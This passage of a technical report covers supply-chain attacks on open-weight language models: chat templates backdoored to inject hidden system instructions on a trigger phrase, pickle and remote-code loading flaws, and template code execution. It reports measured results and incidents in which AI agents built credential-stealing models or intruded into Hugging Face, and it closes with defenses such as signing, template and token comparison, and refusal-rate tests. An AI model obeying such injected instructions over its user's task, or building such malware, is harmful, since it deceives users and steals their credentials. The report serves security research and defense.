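The attacker needs a copy of an open-weight model, ordinary software for editing the file, and an account on a site such as Hugging Face. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data, the victim's computers or anyone's conversations. The attack works only if people download the altered copy and run it with its built-in template. This is plausible, because people already rely on compressed copies made by volunteers and often take a high download count as a sign that a file is safe.

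The attacker also has to wait for a user to write the trigger by chance, so it must be common enough to come up but rare enough that the backdoor probably goes unnoticed. Fogel and colleagues used ordinary phrases of four to six words as triggers and added them to the test requests. Their success rates therefore measure how often the attack works once a trigger appears, not how often real users would write one.

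Fogel considers the risk lower for models with simple formats, since the inference engine often supplies its own template. The risk is higher for models that call tools, reason or process images, because they tend to need custom templates, and users expect these to look unfamiliar. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, replaces the templates it recognizes with its own versions, according to the documentation of *ggufdoctor*, a tool for checking templates. However, it does not recognize most templates.

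### Tests on 18 models

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model in four conditions, combining a clean or altered template with requests with or without the trigger phrase. This design separates the effect of the backdoor from any effect of the phrase alone.

In one experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Each model answered 500 questions in each condition. On average, the models were right 89.6% of the time with the clean template and no trigger, but 14.8% of the time with the altered template and the trigger.

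In another experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The address never appeared in the three control conditions. When the trigger activated the backdoor, a plainly visible link appeared in 91% of replies on average. Two versions that made the address harder to spot worked 81% and 68% of the time.

The table gives the results for ten of the models. The last column is for the visible link.

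| Model | Correct answers, clean template | Correct answers, backdoor triggered | Link included, backdoor triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 7.2% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.4% | 17.2% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.4% | 2.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.8% | 29.6% | 100% |
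| Mistral 7B | 85.8% | 2.6% | 88% |
| Mistral 8B | 88.4% | 29.2% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.8% | 4.4% | 100% |

Qwen3 4B still answered about two thirds of the questions correctly, but it wasn't resistant to hidden instructions in general, because it included the link every time. Perhaps it tended to avoid false answers, or was bad at producing them.

The wrong answers were fluent and confident. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, named Sydney as the capital of Australia. Many readers would catch that error, but fewer would notice that the model dated Nikola Tesla's arrival in the United States to 1881 instead of 1884.

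In the control conditions, accuracy changed by at most 1.7 percentage points on average, and much of this probably came from the wording of the trigger. For three models run on llama.cpp, adding the trigger phrase under the clean template changed accuracy by 1 to 2.8 points. Switching to the altered template without the trigger changed it by at most 0.2 points, which is presumably rounding noise because both templates produce identical text without the trigger.

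Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests on those three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) with Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Accuracy with the backdoor triggered was between 2% and 10% in all 12 combinations of model and engine. The backdoor uses only conditions and added text, which any engine must support to run normal templates. All these tests used greedy decoding, so they don't show whether random sampling would make the attack less reliable.

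### Agents with tools

A wrong date in a chat reply does limited damage, but an agent can act on a hidden instruction. Fogel and colleagues ran 3,868 agent episodes on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, two existing benchmarks that measure whether planted text can hijack an agent. An attack succeeded if the agent used its tools to carry out the attacker's goal.

| Model | AgentDojo, triggered | Agent Security Bench, altered template without trigger | Agent Security Bench, triggered |
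|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

Without the trigger, the success rate on AgentDojo never exceeded 0.8%. One passage in the paper treats Mistral's two triggered results as matching, but they differ by 22 points in the detailed tables. On Agent Security Bench, gpt-oss did what the attacker wanted in 15% of episodes even when the backdoor was dormant, so the backdoor accounts for only a little over half of its 33.5% success rate with the trigger.

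Qwen3's low attack success rates don't show that it is safer, because it rarely refused the hidden instruction. Fogel and colleagues read the records of the AgentDojo episodes in which the attack failed and found that in about 46% of them, Qwen3 reasoned only about the user's task. In another 28%, it ran out of tokens while still reasoning, and in 15% it tried to carry out the instruction but got an account number wrong. Whenever the attack succeeded, Qwen3 mentioned the hidden instruction in its reasoning and gave it priority.

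A user might notice an active backdoor because the model completes fewer of the user's own tasks. On AgentDojo, gpt-oss's completion rate for these tasks fell from 54% to 34% when the backdoor was active, and Mistral's fell from 35% to 16%. With the altered template but no trigger, the rates changed by up to 7.4 points, which the researchers attribute mostly to variation between runs.

The researchers also built two demonstrations with realistic agents. A shopping agent on a mock store sent the details of a test payment card to a server the researchers controlled. A coding agent working on a web application added code that collected login credentials. Each demonstration had only four or five triggered trials, so the results show that these attacks are possible but not how reliable they are.

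### Why filters on user messages miss it

Many deployers check a user's message with a filter before passing it on. Suppose a bank's chatbot does this, and a customer asks an ordinary question that happens to contain a trigger. The steps are:

1. The filter reads the customer's message and finds nothing wrong, because nothing is wrong with it.
2. The application sends the message to the inference engine.
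3. The template adds the hidden instruction while turning the conversation into text.
4. The model reads the instruction as part of the system prompt, which it has learned to treat as authoritative.

The filter worked, but it ran before the harmful text existed. A filter on the reply has a better chance because it could block a suspicious link, but it would have trouble catching a wrong date unless it checked facts. A deployer could also inspect the full rendered text just before it reaches the model, but according to Fogel, security products normally monitor only the traffic between the application and the inference engine.

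The agent benchmarks include defenses against planted text, but most had little effect. These defenses are designed for attacks where the instructions arrive in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so they mark that material as untrusted. They don't mark a hidden instruction in the system prompt. On Agent Security Bench, a defense that puts delimiters around text lowered the attack success rate against Mistral only from 83% to 79%. Another, which warns the model against following planted instructions, lowered it to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its harmless tasks. The same warning made no real difference for Qwen3.

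### Whether more capable models are at greater risk

Fogel and colleagues argue that the attack works because training rewards models for following instructions from a trusted position. If so, a model that follows such instructions more faithfully would also follow hidden ones more faithfully.

The results by size partly support this. In the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, accuracy under attack fell steadily as the models got larger, from 19.2% to 0.2% for Llama 3. But the newer Qwen3 8B kept far more of its accuracy than Qwen2.5 7B, and the newer Mistral 8B kept more than Mistral 7B. Larger models may also just be better at inventing plausible errors, which is a separate skill from following instructions.

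The paper's other evidence is weaker. It compares attack success with scores on SORRY-Bench and treats a high score as a sign of good instruction-following. But those scores measure compliance with unsafe requests, and a model could follow ordinary instructions very well while refusing nearly all unsafe ones. Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link.

Alignment training gives limited protection against hidden instructions in chat templates. An instruction to recommend a certain website or use a certain software package can look completely legitimate, so the model has little reason to refuse it.

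### An independent test, and altered tokenizers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, independently reached a similar result in *BadTemplate*. Their templates contained a hidden instruction to assign the wrong category to any text containing a trigger. They tested six open and three closed models on five datasets and reported a 100% success rate in the best case. The instruction was easy to follow, since the models only had to sort text by a simple rule. Outsiders can't edit a closed model's template, so the three closed-model tests presumably show only how those models respond to the same text in a system prompt.

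Wang and colleagues call the altered component a "malicious tokenizer", but their attack changes only the template stored with the tokenizer, not how the tokenizer splits text. There is little evidence on other changes to tokenizer files. According to the documentation for *c4nary*, a free scanner for GGUF files, tokenizer files can contain rules that rewrite text on its way into or out of the model, and a related settings file can stop a model from producing the tokens it uses to refuse. The scanner checks for both. The developer lists these as possible problems without measuring how well such attacks would work, so the list is a reason to check the files but not evidence that the attacks succeed.

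### Whether such files exist in the wild

Pillar and Fujitsu made their own altered files, so their experiments don't show how common the attack is. In February 2026, Fogel called this an open question in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*. Two large surveys have since examined or reported on public files, and neither identified a real attack.

Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a survey by the software company Splunk, using data from January 2026, when Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models. Hodgkinson's program fetched only the first part of each file, which holds the template. Removing duplicates left about 50 templates to inspect. Where the template inside a file differed from the one shown in its repository, the differences were in style or structure, or adapted the template to a different engine. Hodgkinson concludes that the attack is "a plausible but currently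 unexploited risk".

The figure of 50 is surprisingly low, since Fogel and colleagues counted about 2,600 distinct templates on Hugging Face in the same month. The two counts may use different definitions, but Hodgkinson doesn't explain the filtering in enough detail to tell. If the filtering grouped similar templates, it could have hidden a small malicious edit, because an added instruction takes up only a few lines of a template that may have hundreds.

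The *c4nary* survey is larger and easier to assess. Its developer listed 192,032 GGUF repositories and analyzed 137,698 templates, using rules to detect suspicious logic without running the templates. The scanner raised its most serious warning for 28 repositories. In 24 of these, the template tries to run code on the user's computer, which is a different attack. The other four change the model's behavior when certain content appears in a conversation, as in the Pillar attack. All 28 look like tests or research files.

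This is fairly good evidence that crude versions of the attack were rare among the files examined, but it doesn't rule out careful ones. The survey covered one file per repository, and the scanner's developer warns that it can't prove a model safe. Neither survey covered private company repositories, which may contain copies of public models.

Harmless changes are much more common, and they make malicious ones harder to find. In September 2026, *ggufdoctor*'s developers sampled the 400 most-downloaded GGUF repositories and could compare 185 of them with the original model. In 26 of these (14%), the template produced a different prompt from the original's for at least one test conversation. Most of the differences affected tool calling, and one was in a file that Qwen itself released. Repackagers edit templates to fix bugs, add features or suit a particular engine, so a difference from the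 original justifies a closer look but is weak evidence of an attack.

### What the platforms scan for, and how they responded

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face to test whether its automated checks would catch them. The site scans uploads for malware and for files that can run code when loaded, partly with tools from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. The paper shows a completed scan with no warnings for one of the models, an altered Phi-4-mini. The researchers later removed all the files. Wang and colleagues also found that Hugging Face's checks missed their altered tokenizers. When they asked a language model to judge the templates instead, it caught only a small fraction.

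The scanners worked as designed. JFrog's *GGUF-SSTI* explains that the company analyzes the template in every GGUF model, but it looks for code that could run on the user's computer, as in the 2024 vulnerability CVE-2024-34359. A hidden instruction is ordinary text and contains no such code. For the same reason, fixing that vulnerability does not protect a system from this attack.

Pillar reported the problem to Hugging Face on June 6, 2025. Hugging Face asked for more information and replied on June 13 that this was not a vulnerability but a matter of how its site displays templates. It planned no immediate changes but said it would consider the issue in future designs. On June 20, Pillar also contacted the makers of LM Studio, a program for downloading and running models. They answered the same day that users are responsible for reviewing models and choosing ones they trust.

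Hugging Face's position has some logic. Legitimate templates also add text to conversations, as Qwen2.5's does with its default system message. Scanning for malicious text therefore requires judging its purpose, which is harder than spotting code that tries to take over a computer. But *c4nary*'s developer reviewed its most serious warnings and reported no false alarms, so a platform could at least flag the obvious cases. LM Studio's answer is harder to defend. Pillar found in 2025 that the program loaded templates automatically and didn't show them on the screen where users choose a model, and few users could judge a template even if they saw it.

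In the May 2026 version of their paper, Fogel and colleagues wrote that neither company had committed to a fix. Two of them gave a talk on November 6, 2026, and its abstract, published by the software security organization OWASP (2026), still describes the template as the one component that Hugging Face's automated scans don't check. Pillar has a commercial interest in this gap, but the altered uploads support its account of the scans.

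The same abstract announces a free scanner that combines fixed rules with a classifier trained on a large collection of templates. The researchers have also proposed adding chat templates to CycloneDX, a standard for listing the components of software, so that developers could sign templates and users could confirm that nobody had changed them. Signatures avoid having to judge intent, but they only help if developers sign their templates and the programs that load models check the signatures.

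### Using a template as a safeguard

Because a template processes every conversation before the model sees it, a deployer can also use one to make a model safer. Fogel and colleagues wrote a template that removes any role markers from a user's message, so that a user can't pretend to be the system or the assistant. It then labels the message as untrusted content. They tested it alone and with a safety prompt on 100 jailbreaks (prompts that people had written to get around a model's refusals). These are the shares of jailbreaks that each model refused:

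| Model | Neither | Safety prompt only | Safety template only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 29% | 39% | 29% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 84% | 87% | 93% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46% | 47% | 53% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 73% | 70% | 63% |
| Phi 3.1 Mini | 63% | 71% | 73% | 79% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 72% | 73% | 84% | 88% |

The paper gives the average gain from using both the safety prompt and the template as 12.5%. The table shows that this means percentage points, with the rounded average rising from 61% to 73%. On average, the safety prompt alone added 6 points and the template alone about 8, so the template contributed something that the prompt did not. Llama 3.1 did worse with both than with either one alone. With only 100 jailbreaks per model, this could be chance, but it is a reason to test the combination on each model before relying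 on it.

The researchers also asked each model 100 harmless questions, and the only refusal came from gpt-oss with both measures. This is a weak test of needless refusals because the questions were plain factual ones, unlike the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest.

A safety template's protection also lasts only as long as the deployer controls which template is used. Anyone who can replace the template can remove the protection, and an engine that uses its own template will drop the protection even without an attack.

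## Model files that run code when loaded

An altered chat template changes the text a model reads, but some model files can run a program on the computer that loads them. The program gets the same access as the software that loaded the model, so it can read any passwords and keys that software can read. It can also change the prompt, the template or the filters around the model.

Loading a model can run code in three main ways. The weights can be in a file format that holds instructions as well as numbers, the repository can include Python code that the loading software runs, or the software can give a chat template too much access to the computer. A fake model that appeared on Hugging Face on November 24, 2026, was built to use all three. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by JFrog, reports that the model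 was presented as a tuned copy of Llama 3.2 1B, but its files held a credential-stealing program instead of real weights.

### Pickle and safetensors

Pickle is Python's built-in serialization format, used to save a program's data to a file and load it again later. It can save almost any Python object, so a researcher can store a half-trained model and all its settings in one step. PyTorch, the library most developers use to train models, adopted pickle for saving weights.

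A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding each object, and an instruction can tell Python to call a function. Whoever makes the file chooses the function, so opening a stranger's pickle file amounts to running a program they wrote. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face that used this method to open a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can send commands to the victim's computer.

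PyTorch's remedy was a restricted loading mode called "weights only", which accepts arrays of numbers and a few other simple kinds of data. PyTorch's documentation described this mode as safe, according to OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, an entry in a database of open-source flaws. But Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* credits Ji'an Zhou with discovering that a malicious file could still run code in this mode. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.) The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025). Users who had followed the official advice and turned the mode on by hand in an older version were therefore still exposed. Version 2.6.0 also made the restricted mode the default.

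A second flaw in the same mode became public in January 2026. A malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory and might then run code, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw, but fixes can take a long time to reach users. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747*, for example, lists the PyTorch packages as vulnerable in two releases of Debian, a popular version of Linux.

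A restricted pickle loader has to decide which instructions are harmless. Hugging Face's safetensors format avoids this problem because it contains no instructions. The file starts with a list of the name, shape and position of each of the model's arrays, and the rest is plain numbers. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects a file unless the listed arrays exactly fill the rest of it, so nobody can append a program to the end. GGUF files don't use pickle either, but programs that load them ignore anything after the last array.

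Safetensors protects only the weights file. The chat template, the configuration and any Python code are in separate files. The format also accepts any weight values, so a copy that someone has trained to stop refusing requests will load normally. Researchers have hidden malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights, though it stays inert until another program extracts it.

### Code in the repository

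Hugging Face's Transformers library contains the code for common model designs. A developer with a new design can put its Python code in the model's repository, so people can use the model before the library supports it. Qwen-7B-Chat's tokenizer worked this way. Code from the repository can do anything the user can do, so Transformers runs it only if the user turns on a setting called "trust remote code".

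The setting works only if every part of the software checks it, and in several cases some part did not. vLLM, the inference engine, had three such flaws in a row:

- A component for one family of models followed a pointer in the model's configuration file and ran the code it found there, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026).
- From version 0.10.1 until 0.14.0, vLLM followed similar pointers for other models without checking the setting. The Nixpkgs Security Tracker notes that the code ran as the server started, before it had handled a single request.
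- Until version 0.18.0, two model files had the setting permanently switched on. vLLM therefore ran remote code even for operators who had explicitly turned it off, as NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* describes.

The last flaw was in a different part of the program, and neither earlier repair fixed it, according to OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59*. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* explains that the flaw mainly affected people running Nemotron VL or Kimi K2.5. An operator who loaded Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot's own repository would have run only Moonshot's code, so the main danger came from altered copies.

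The Transformers library had a more widespread problem. One field in a model's configuration file could make the library download code from another repository and run it without warning, even when the setting that allows such code to run was off. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that this affected even organizations that followed Hugging Face's security guidance.

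Sources disagree about who was exposed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* lists only versions from 4.56.0 (August 2025) until 5.3.0, and only for users who had installed the optional kernels package. Pluto discovered the flaw and identifies the release that introduced it, so its account is probably the better one.

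Hugging Face quietly released the fix in early March 2026, and Pluto published its findings on June 4. An article reposted on longform.social reports that vulnerable versions still accounted for 7 to 8 million downloads a week, about a quarter of all installations. The number of exposed computers must be lower, because many of those downloads come from automated systems and not everyone installs the optional package.

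In Transformers 5.2.0, the downloaded configuration for an image-matching model could override the user's refusal to run remote code, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026). In July 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in Hugging Face's library for image generators that also got around the safeguard.

CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a milder problem in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. The library saved a Python file from the repository before asking for permission, and kept it even if the user refused. It did not run the file, but other software could later run it from the same folder while loading a model the user trusted. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of security flaws, notified Hugging Face on August 4 and knew of no fix when it published on September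 1.

Turning the setting off still blocks the ordinary form of the attack, but because of these flaws it is weak protection on its own, particularly in software that nobody has updated for a few months.

### CVE-2024-34359: a template with too much access

The llama-cpp-python package lets Python programs run GGUF models through llama.cpp. It reads the chat template from the model file and uses Jinja to render each conversation. Templates need to be small programs because chat formats involve loops and conditions, but they have no legitimate reason to open files or start other programs.

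Jinja has an ordinary mode and a sandboxed one. The ordinary mode gives a template access to Python objects, which a hostile template can use to reach functions that run commands on the computer. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* explains that in the sandbox, a template that tries something unsafe causes an error. The ordinary mode suits a website whose own programmers write the templates, but llama-cpp-python used it for templates that came from strangers.

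An attack would work like this:

1. The attacker puts code in a GGUF file's template and uploads the file.
2. The victim loads the model, and llama-cpp-python prepares the template for use.
3. The victim sends a chat message. The package renders the template, and the attacker's code runs with the victim's permissions.

The code therefore ran with the first message, not when the file opened. A user would have noticed nothing unusual, because the template could still format the conversation correctly and the model would reply normally.

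Patrick Peng, a security researcher who goes by Retr0Reg, reported the flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2024-25816* (2024) dates its publication to May 10, 2024. It affected versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 and scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity, according to GitLab's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024). The developers fixed it in version 0.2.72 by rendering templates in the sandbox, and NVD's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024) links to the change. GitLab's page still listed no solution in April 2026, nearly two years after the fix, so a deployer who checked only there would have missed it.

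Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2024-34359 llama-cpp-python* also lists a statistical forecast of a 59% chance that attackers will try to exploit the flaw within 30 days. Docker Scout lists 0.2% for the 2025 PyTorch flaw. The forecasts change daily and are only estimates, but they suggest that an old version of llama-cpp-python is still dangerous to run.

Transformers, by contrast, renders templates in a sandbox, and llama.cpp has its own restricted engine that doesn't use Python. ThreatRoundup warns that some inference servers still use plain Jinja, which is presumably why the fake Llama model included a template attack more than two years after Peng's report.

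### What malicious models have done

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built the fake Llama model. The agent, called ARTEX, was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and JFrog could not identify the person directing it. The malicious code collected the settings that servers keep in memory, which often include passwords and access keys, and uploaded them to a repository the attacker controlled on Hugging Face itself. Fourteen seconds after the model was uploaded, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys.

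Five hours later, the same account released another model under a new name. This one seemed to target a particular model-serving system. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

An earlier case appears to have reached many more people. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model for removing personal information. The fake copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added instructions to run a program from the repository. On Windows, the program fetched malware that stole saved browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. HiddenLayer, which sells security tools for AI, told anyone who had run the program to treat their computer as fully compromised.

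Users ran the program themselves, so this attack didn't require a flaw in any model format. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Download counts are therefore a poor guide to whether a model is safe. Another account had uploaded six repositories with nearly identical malware in April, some named after well-known models.

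In July 2026, an intruder got into Hugging Face's own systems with a malicious dataset, which ran code through a remote-code loader and a template in the dataset's configuration. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent and reports no evidence of tampering with public models. According to Cardiet's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI later identified the agent as its own models, which it had been testing on a hacking benchmark with their refusals deliberately weakened. If the intruder had altered popular models, people could have downloaded harmful copies from the developers' official pages.

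### Why a sandbox does not stop added instructions

A sandbox can stop a template from opening files or running commands, but not from adding text to the conversation, because every chat template has to do that. The altered templates that Fogel and colleagues tested therefore still work on software with the 2024 repair.

The table shows which protections apply to which kind of file, assuming that the protections themselves have no bugs.

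| Protection | Pickle file that runs code | Python code in the repository | Template that runs code | Template that adds instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors weights | Blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Remote code turned off | Not blocked | Blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Sandboxed template | Not blocked | Not blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |

Until late 2026, the known examples of the last kind looked like tests or research files. Then, on November 26, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two attackers. The models had 2,428 downloads in total, but some people may have downloaded a file more than once, and Düzgün doesn't report how many people ran one.

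In the larger campaign, two model files each had a Windows program hidden after the last array. The program would give an attacker remote control of the computer, but nothing in the file could start it. On the day of the scan, the attacker changed both chat templates so that the model would begin each reply with a command for the user to run, which would unpack and start the hidden program.

In the other campaign, a trigger phrase made the template insert a false system instruction. The instruction told any agent that could run commands to download and run a script.

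Neither attacker had to escape from the restricted template engine. The template only added text, and a person or an agent had to run the code. With a chatbot that has no tools, the attacker still has to persuade the user to run the code. An agent that can run commands may do it without asking anyone, so sandboxing the template protects the agent much less, and the agent's own permissions matter more.

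### What the hub's scans miss

According to Fogel and colleagues, Hugging Face checks each upload for known malware, unsafe pickle files, other dangerous model formats (with Protect AI's tool) and vulnerabilities in binary files (with JFrog's). These checks mostly look for code that would run on the user's computer, and the researchers' altered templates passed all of them.

The cases from 2026 show other gaps. The second ARTEX model had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning about the model. Düzgün's five models were still online on November 27. Düzgün reports that antivirus programs did not recognize one of the hidden programs in its compressed form. Düzgün also publishes a free tool that looks for hidden data and suspicious templates and can rebuild a clean GGUF file without changing the weights.

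Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, so malicious files of this kind seem to be very rare. But Düzgün could only count what the scan recognized, and the scan ran after Hugging Face had removed the ARTEX and Privacy Filter copies. None of these reports gives a detection rate, which would require running the scans on a large set of known malicious files and counting how many they catch.

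### What this means for safety tests

Code that runs at load time can change any part of a model's packaging, including the template $T$, the system prompt $s$ and the sampling settings $d$. It can also switch off a filter that checks the replies, or alter the weights $\theta$ in memory without changing the file on disk.

Suppose a health insurer tests a model on a clean computer and finds that it answers 2% of harmful requests. The insurer then installs a repackaged copy that runs code to delete the safety prompt on its public server. Comparing the weights would show no difference, but the 2% figure would no longer describe the model that customers use. The rate could be far higher, as it was for Mistral 7B Instruct without Meta's safety prompt.

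Repeating the test on the public server would be better but still not conclusive. The code could start making changes only after a week, or change only some customers' conversations. It could also alter the test's records if they are on the same machine.

In the cases above where code ran on a victim's computer, the attackers wanted passwords, keys or control of the machine. None of the reports describes a change to a model's refusals, so the risk to safety behavior is inferred from what such code can do. The inference is fairly safe, since changing a system prompt is easier than most of what this malware did.

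## How a deployer can check a copy of a model

Comparing weights would not have protected the health insurer in the last example, so a deployer also needs to check where the files came from, what the package contains, what text reaches the model and how often the model refuses. A copy can pass one of these checks and fail another. Someone who rents a hosted model can inspect very little of this and has to rely mostly on statistical tests of the replies.

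### Origin: versions, hashes and signatures

A model repository can change after the model is released. If the insurer's server downloads the latest version every time it starts, it will pick up any edit the uploader has made since the last test. The insurer can avoid this by pinning a version, which means always loading one exact revision. Pinning would have helped in one of the campaigns Düzgün found, where the attacker changed the chat templates of models that were already online. It also preserves old bugs, so someone still has to review and test the developer's updates.

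A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different number. If the insurer's hash matches the developer's, the two files are the same. The insurer has to get the developer's hash from somewhere an attacker can't edit, because anyone who uploads an altered model can post the altered file's hash next to it.

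A digital signature avoids this problem by tying the hash to a publisher. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard for signing models. A separate signature file lists the hash of every file in a release, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and one signature covers the whole list. If someone replaced only the chat template, the weights would still match, but the signature check would fail.

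The project released version 1.0 of its software in April 2025, according to HiddenLayer, which helped to develop it. Some large publishers have adopted the standard. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* reports that IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 models it puts on Hugging Face. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to check that nobody has added, removed or modified a file, and that the signature belongs to IBM's own account. Checking the account is essential because a valid signature could come from someone else.

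A signature from an intermediary shows that the files are the ones the intermediary published. For example, NVIDIA's catalog has a "signed" badge on a page for Meta's Llama 3.1, but the signature is NVIDIA's, so the deployer still has to trust NVIDIA to have copied Meta's model correctly.

Signatures help least with GGUF files, the compressed models that hobbyists and small companies often run. Compressing a model creates a new file, which the developer's signature can't cover. Fogel and colleagues point out that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or any record of how they were built. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes a more advanced level of signing that records which earlier model each file came from. Until repackagers do this, a deployer can download the developer's signed original and compress it in-house.

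None of these checks shows that a model is safe. Kimi K2's faulty chat template came from Moonshot's own repository, so a signature on it would have been valid.

### Package: comparing the template with the original

A deployer who uses a repackaged file can extract its chat template and compare it with the developer's. Fogel and colleagues released a small program that extracts and compares the templates in two GGUF files. It computes a hash of each template, reports whether the hashes match, and shows any added or removed lines. It also returns a code that an automated release process can use to stop a deployment. The backdoors in their study added fewer than ten lines, which are easy to miss in a long template but obvious in a comparison.

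Fogel and colleagues nevertheless doubt that this check is practical at scale. Organizations often edit templates for good reasons, such as to add a system prompt or a safety rule, and a plain comparison would flag these edits too. The differences in *ggufdoctor*'s sample suggest that such alarms would be common.

This objection is strong for a site like Hugging Face, which would have to judge thousands of differences. It is much weaker for the insurer, which runs perhaps three models and could read every changed line in an afternoon. After approving a template, the insurer can save the template's hash and investigate only when the hash changes, so its own customizations cause no further alarms.

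For large collections, Fogel and colleagues suggest searching instead for templates that check the user's message for particular words and then add an instruction to the system prompt. This search would have flagged both altered files they considered. They warn that an attacker who expects the search can disguise the logic, so a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence of an unaltered template than a match with the original is.

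A deployer can compare the tokenizer's configuration, the list of control tokens, the default system prompt and the sampling settings in the same way. But this comparison can't show which template is in use, because the engine or its operator may have substituted another.

### Input: comparing the tokens the model receives

To find out what the model really receives, a deployer can render some test conversations twice, once with the developer's reference software and once through the real application, and compare the results token by token. Replies vary between runs, but the input shouldn't, so the two lists should match exactly. (Some templates insert today's date, which the tester has to hold fixed.)

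Suppose the insurer tests Qwen with a single user message, "hello". In the notation from the start of this report, the two renderings might be:

`Reference: OPEN user ↵ hello CLOSE ↵ OPEN assistant ↵`

`Application: OPEN user ↵ hello CLOSE ↵`

The two token lists match until the application's list ends. The reference list continues with token 151644, the opening marker, so the application has left out the generation prompt. The same fault made Kimi K2 miss many tool calls on vLLM.

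Deployers need to compare token IDs as well as text, because a control token that the tokenizer has split into ordinary fragments looks the same on screen as an intact one.

The test conversations should cover the cases where templates tend to differ: no system prompt, several turns, a tool call with no other text, a tool result, reasoning switched on and off, and a user message that contains the text of a control token. A few dozen conversations are probably enough. The test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything, so a deployer can repeat it after every software update.

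This check would catch a missing system prompt, a stray space or an old instruction restored by other code, as long as the tester captures the input right before it reaches the model. But the reference can itself be wrong, as gpt-oss users found. The check would also miss a backdoored template if none of the test conversations contained the trigger, because the template produces the correct tokens without it.

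Few hosts return the input tokens, but most report how many there were, because they charge by the token. If a host counts 300 tokens for a message that should take 12, it has probably added instructions. A matching count is only weak evidence that the tokens are the right ones.

### Behavior: comparing refusals

The insurer now sends harmful requests to its copy and to a reference copy, such as the developer's original weights run with the recommended software. It should use the same system prompt, temperature, top-p, length limit and grader for both. If the insurer plans to use its own system prompt, it should test with that prompt too.

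Suppose that the reference refuses 95% of 400 harmful requests and the copy refuses 90% of 400 others. The 95% interval for the difference is

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two refusal rates and $n$ is the number of requests sent to each model. This gives 5 points plus or minus 3.6, or about 1.4 to 8.6. The copy is probably less safe, though the loss could be small. With 100 requests each, the interval runs from −2.3 to 12.3. It includes zero, so the difference could be chance, but it also includes a loss of 12 points. A result like that doesn't show that the copy is fine.

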